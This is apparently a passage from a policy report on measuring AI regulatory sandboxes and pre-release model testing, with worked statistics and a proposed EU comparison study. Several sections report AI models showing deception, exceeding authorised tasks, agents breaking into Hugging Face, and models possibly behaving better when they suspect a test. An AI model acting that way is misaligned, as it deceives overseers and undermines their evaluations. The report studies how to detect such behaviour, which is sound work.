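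This is better evidence than any figure on investment, because it concerns harm and has a comparison group. It is still weak, because six complaints are consistent with a true rate from about one in 1,800 services to one in 10,600. Complaints also miss much of the harm that Utah defines. A tenant who never learns of a right to contest an eviction has no reason to complain about the adviser who failed to mention it. If only one harmed client in 50 complained, six complaints would mean 300 harmed clients, or one for every 78 services. Some harmed clients of lawyers don't complain either, so the comparison with lawyers is more useful than the rate itself, provided that harmed clients in both groups are equally likely to complain.

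A longer evaluation is in progress. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, count 76,216 services by January 2024. They use the office's monthly activity reports, a survey answered by 35 of 90 companies and organisations, discussions with six of the scheme's leaders, and official documents. They did not survey clients or use a comparison group. Their institute also developed the model that Utah largely followed in designing the sandbox, so an independent evaluator would be more convincing.

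The figures don't cover the riskiest ideas. The office rates each provider's model as low, moderate or high innovation, and by January 2024 it had authorised only one high-innovation provider, which withdrew before serving anybody. Utah's record is therefore reassuring about fairly cautious changes to legal services, but it can't show what would happen if software gave legal advice with no lawyer involved.

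### Tests that changed a release

Tests of frontier models have changed what reached the public in several cases. The clearest example of a test leading to a repair is CAISI's discovery of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI or an outside researcher might have found the flaws later, so the benefit was that attackers had less time to exploit them.

Other improvements are harder to credit to government testers. The time AISI's experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse grew roughly fortyfold between the two models they compared. But developers were also working on safeguards for their own reasons, and nobody has separated the effect of that work from the effect of government testing.

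OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, went further because it kept a whole model off the market. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's tests found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned launch is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI took the results seriously. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it was under unusual scrutiny after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. We cannot tell from this episode whether a government test would have had the same effect, or how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done.

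Published successes also have a selection problem. Developers readily announce flaws that they fixed quickly, while most of CAISI's evaluations have no detailed public report. The share of reported flaws that developers fix before launch would be much more informative than a few examples. An institute could publish that share for all developers combined without describing any of the flaws.

Even a perfect record of repairs would not show how many flaws the testers missed. A developer could estimate this by hiding known flaws in a copy of its model and giving the copy to testers who do not know where the flaws are. If the testers found 15 of 20, they would have missed a quarter, though with so few planted flaws the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. The exercise would still give governments a measure of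 their testers' skill.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests may understate the harm an AI model would do after deployment if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 96 percent of cases.

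Considering the possibility is not the same as behaving differently because of it. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, the effect on the results can be large. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the model is suspicious, *a* the rate of harmful actions when it is suspicious, and *b* the rate when it is not. The overall rate is then

*r* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rate is 0.1 percent when the model is suspicious (*a*) and 5 percent when it isn't (*b*). In a test where the model is suspicious 96 percent of the time, the overall rate is about 0.3 percent. If the model is suspicious only 10 percent of the time during customers' ordinary work, the overall rate there is about 4.5 percent, 15 times as high.

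Evaluators can reduce the problem of models suspecting a test by separately analysing the runs in which the model expresses no suspicion. If a model takes no harmful actions in 1,000 runs but expresses suspicion in 96 percent of them, only 40 runs remain. Those 40 are consistent with a harmful action rate of up to about 7 percent, whereas the full 1,000 seem to limit it to 0.3 percent. The true rate could be even higher than 7 percent, since a model may suspect a test without writing this down.

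More realistic tests also help. Evaluators can rebuild tests from real tasks, with real file names, unfinished work and ordinary mistakes, and check whether the model's behaviour changes when it is less likely to identify them as tests. No test can reproduce everything, so an authority should compare its test results with what happens after launch and distrust a test that repeatedly shows lower rates of problems than actual use does.

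METR's October 2026 review covered one part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

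A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so July's conclusion did not automatically apply to the next release. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring, which is a strong argument for letting an outside body read whatever a developer withholds.

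### Catalogues and drills

The makers of risk catalogues mostly publish figures on how large their catalogues are and how much they are used. These figures do not show whether a catalogue helps examiners find hazards they would otherwise miss.

A small experiment could test whether a risk catalogue helps examiners find faults. Forty examiners would each assess the same product, which contains ten planted faults, and a random half of them would have the catalogue. If examiners with the catalogue found seven faults on average and the others found five, that would suggest the catalogue helps with that kind of product. The catalogue could also lead examiners to find fewer faults, because they may stop looking when they reach the end of the list. Some of the planted faults should therefore be of kinds that the catalogue does not mention.

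The obvious measure of a rehearsed intervention is how long it takes to stop a system. The response times from the 2026 incidents at AISI and OpenAI cannot show whether rehearsals help, because the institutions, systems and alarms were all different. A developer with several research teams could better test whether practice speeds up responses by giving half the teams a drill, then timing all of them in a surprise exercise a few months later.

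### A stamp of approval

Critics also say that sandboxes give products unearned credibility. The World Bank warns that admission can look like a regulator's unintentional "stamp of approval". It reports that many banks were keen to partner with PrivyID, an Indonesian company that tested digital signatures for credit card applications, once the company was in the sandbox, when the regulator had agreed to a test but had no results. The funding study by Cornelli and colleagues is consistent with this criticism, since the effect was strongest in the first two to four quarters after entry. They could not rule out that selection itself acted as an endorsement, although the larger gains for small companies suggest that supervision and advice also mattered.

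Germany's financial regulators decided against a sandbox because they were concerned that admitting firms could damage their own reputation or create conflicts of interest. They chose instead to give advice through open consultation days and a contact service for start-ups. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services Fintech and AI* (2026), a campaign group's fact sheet, goes further and calls a sandbox "a convenient mechanism for evading compliance" with consumer protection and other laws. This criticism may be fair for schemes that waive rules, but it doesn't fit the EU's AI sandboxes well because they waive almost none.

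Unlike investors and banks, patients and job applicants usually cannot make their own enquiries about an AI product. If a hospital tells patients that its software has been through a government sandbox, they may check the software's advice less carefully. Researchers could test this by showing people the same product description with and without a mention of the sandbox, then counting how many notice an error in the product's answer.

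Defenders reply that sandboxes teach regulators how a technology works before it spreads. In the World Bank's survey, about 73 percent of regulators said a sandbox had helped build their capacity, and about 85 percent said it had helped them judge whether their rules were suitable. The regulators were assessing their own projects, but the claim is plausible, and a regulator who understands a product should be harder to mislead.

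The same learning may be possible with fewer resources. A survey cited in the review found that regulators' advice offices had helped 2,163 firms and sandboxes had helped 180. When Singapore's financial regulator opened its sandbox, 75 percent of the applications were either withdrawn or went ahead without needing a sandbox. Allen also cites a 2019 report in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

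Allen also objects that the lessons regulators draw from sandboxes are skewed. They learn nothing from companies that don't apply, either because they already comply or because they insist the law does not cover them. Officials who have chosen a company and helped it for months may also come to want it to succeed, and they get most of their information from that company. Allen thinks these officials may be reluctant to share what they learn with other regulators.

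Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) accept in *MARLA*, a paper on learning from the AI Act, that regulators do not automatically learn from experiments. They want authorities to set their aims in advance, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms, and have a route by which findings can change guidance or rules. Spain's 16 published guides provide such a route. The confidentiality of the EU's exit reports makes it hard to report evidence in comparable forms.

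The defence of sandboxes is strongest where officials watch a real product in use. An advice office would not have discovered that staff at one British hospital relied too much on their software. Authorities could easily address part of the credibility problem by forbidding participants to mention the sandbox in advertising until the exit report is published. Companies could then advertise what the tests found, but not admission alone.

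### A study that the EU could run

Financial sandboxes spread across the EU, but according to *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?* (2025), there has never been a genuine effort to measure how well they work, even though the EU plans to use the same tool for AI. The AI sandboxes offer a better opportunity to measure this. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open theirs, and some will open months before others, so the later states can serve as a natural comparison group.

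In early 2027, companies in every country would fill in the same application, even where the sandbox was not yet open. A single panel would then decide which companies met the common admission criteria. Qualified companies in the early countries would enter at once, while those in the late countries would wait. Since both groups had applied and qualified, eagerness and basic quality could not easily explain a later difference between them.

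An independent laboratory would test every product at the time of application and again six months later, without knowing which had been in a sandbox. For hiring software, it could use secret pairs of matched applications. Few countries will fill a sandbox with hiring software, so the laboratory would need to fix a pass-or-fail test for each type of product in advance. The effect of the sandbox is then

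(*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

where *E* and *L* are the failure rates in the early and late countries, 0 marks the first test and 1 the second. Suppose failures fall from 30 to 15 percent in the early countries and from 32 to 26 percent in the late ones. The estimated effect is −15 − (−6), or a reduction of 9 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the late countries removes the improvement that would have happened anyway, as companies everywhere prepare for the duties that begin in December 2027.

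The calculation assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without a sandbox. This may be wrong, because governments that open sandboxes early probably also have better advice services. Where qualified applicants outnumber places, the authority could solve this problem by assigning the places by lottery. Demand for Spain's pilot suggests that there would often be enough applicants for a lottery. Companies that lost could have priority in the next round, after the laboratory had finished its second test.

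A lottery study would need about 120 products in the sandboxes and 120 outside to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30 to 15 percent. Ten countries with 12 places each could provide the sandbox places. A study of each country's whole market would be far less sensitive. If 12 of a country's 200 providers took part and the sandbox cut their failure rate from 30 to 15 percent, the national rate would fall by less than one percentage point, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

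Failures in laboratory tests are only a proxy for harm, so researchers should also follow the same two groups after the products go on sale and count serious incidents. Companies that know their regulator may report more of their incidents, so a higher count could reflect either more harm or more complete reporting. Repeating the secret tests on the versions that customers use would help to tell which. Companies outside the sandboxes would also benefit from any guidance the sandboxes published, so the comparison would underestimate the sandboxes' effect.

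The Commission and the AI Board are due to evaluate the sandboxes together and could commission this study as part of that work. They would have to publish the plan before the first test and the results whatever the outcome. They would also have to start soon, because once every member state has opened its sandbox, there will be no late countries left to compare and only the lotteries could still provide a fair comparison.
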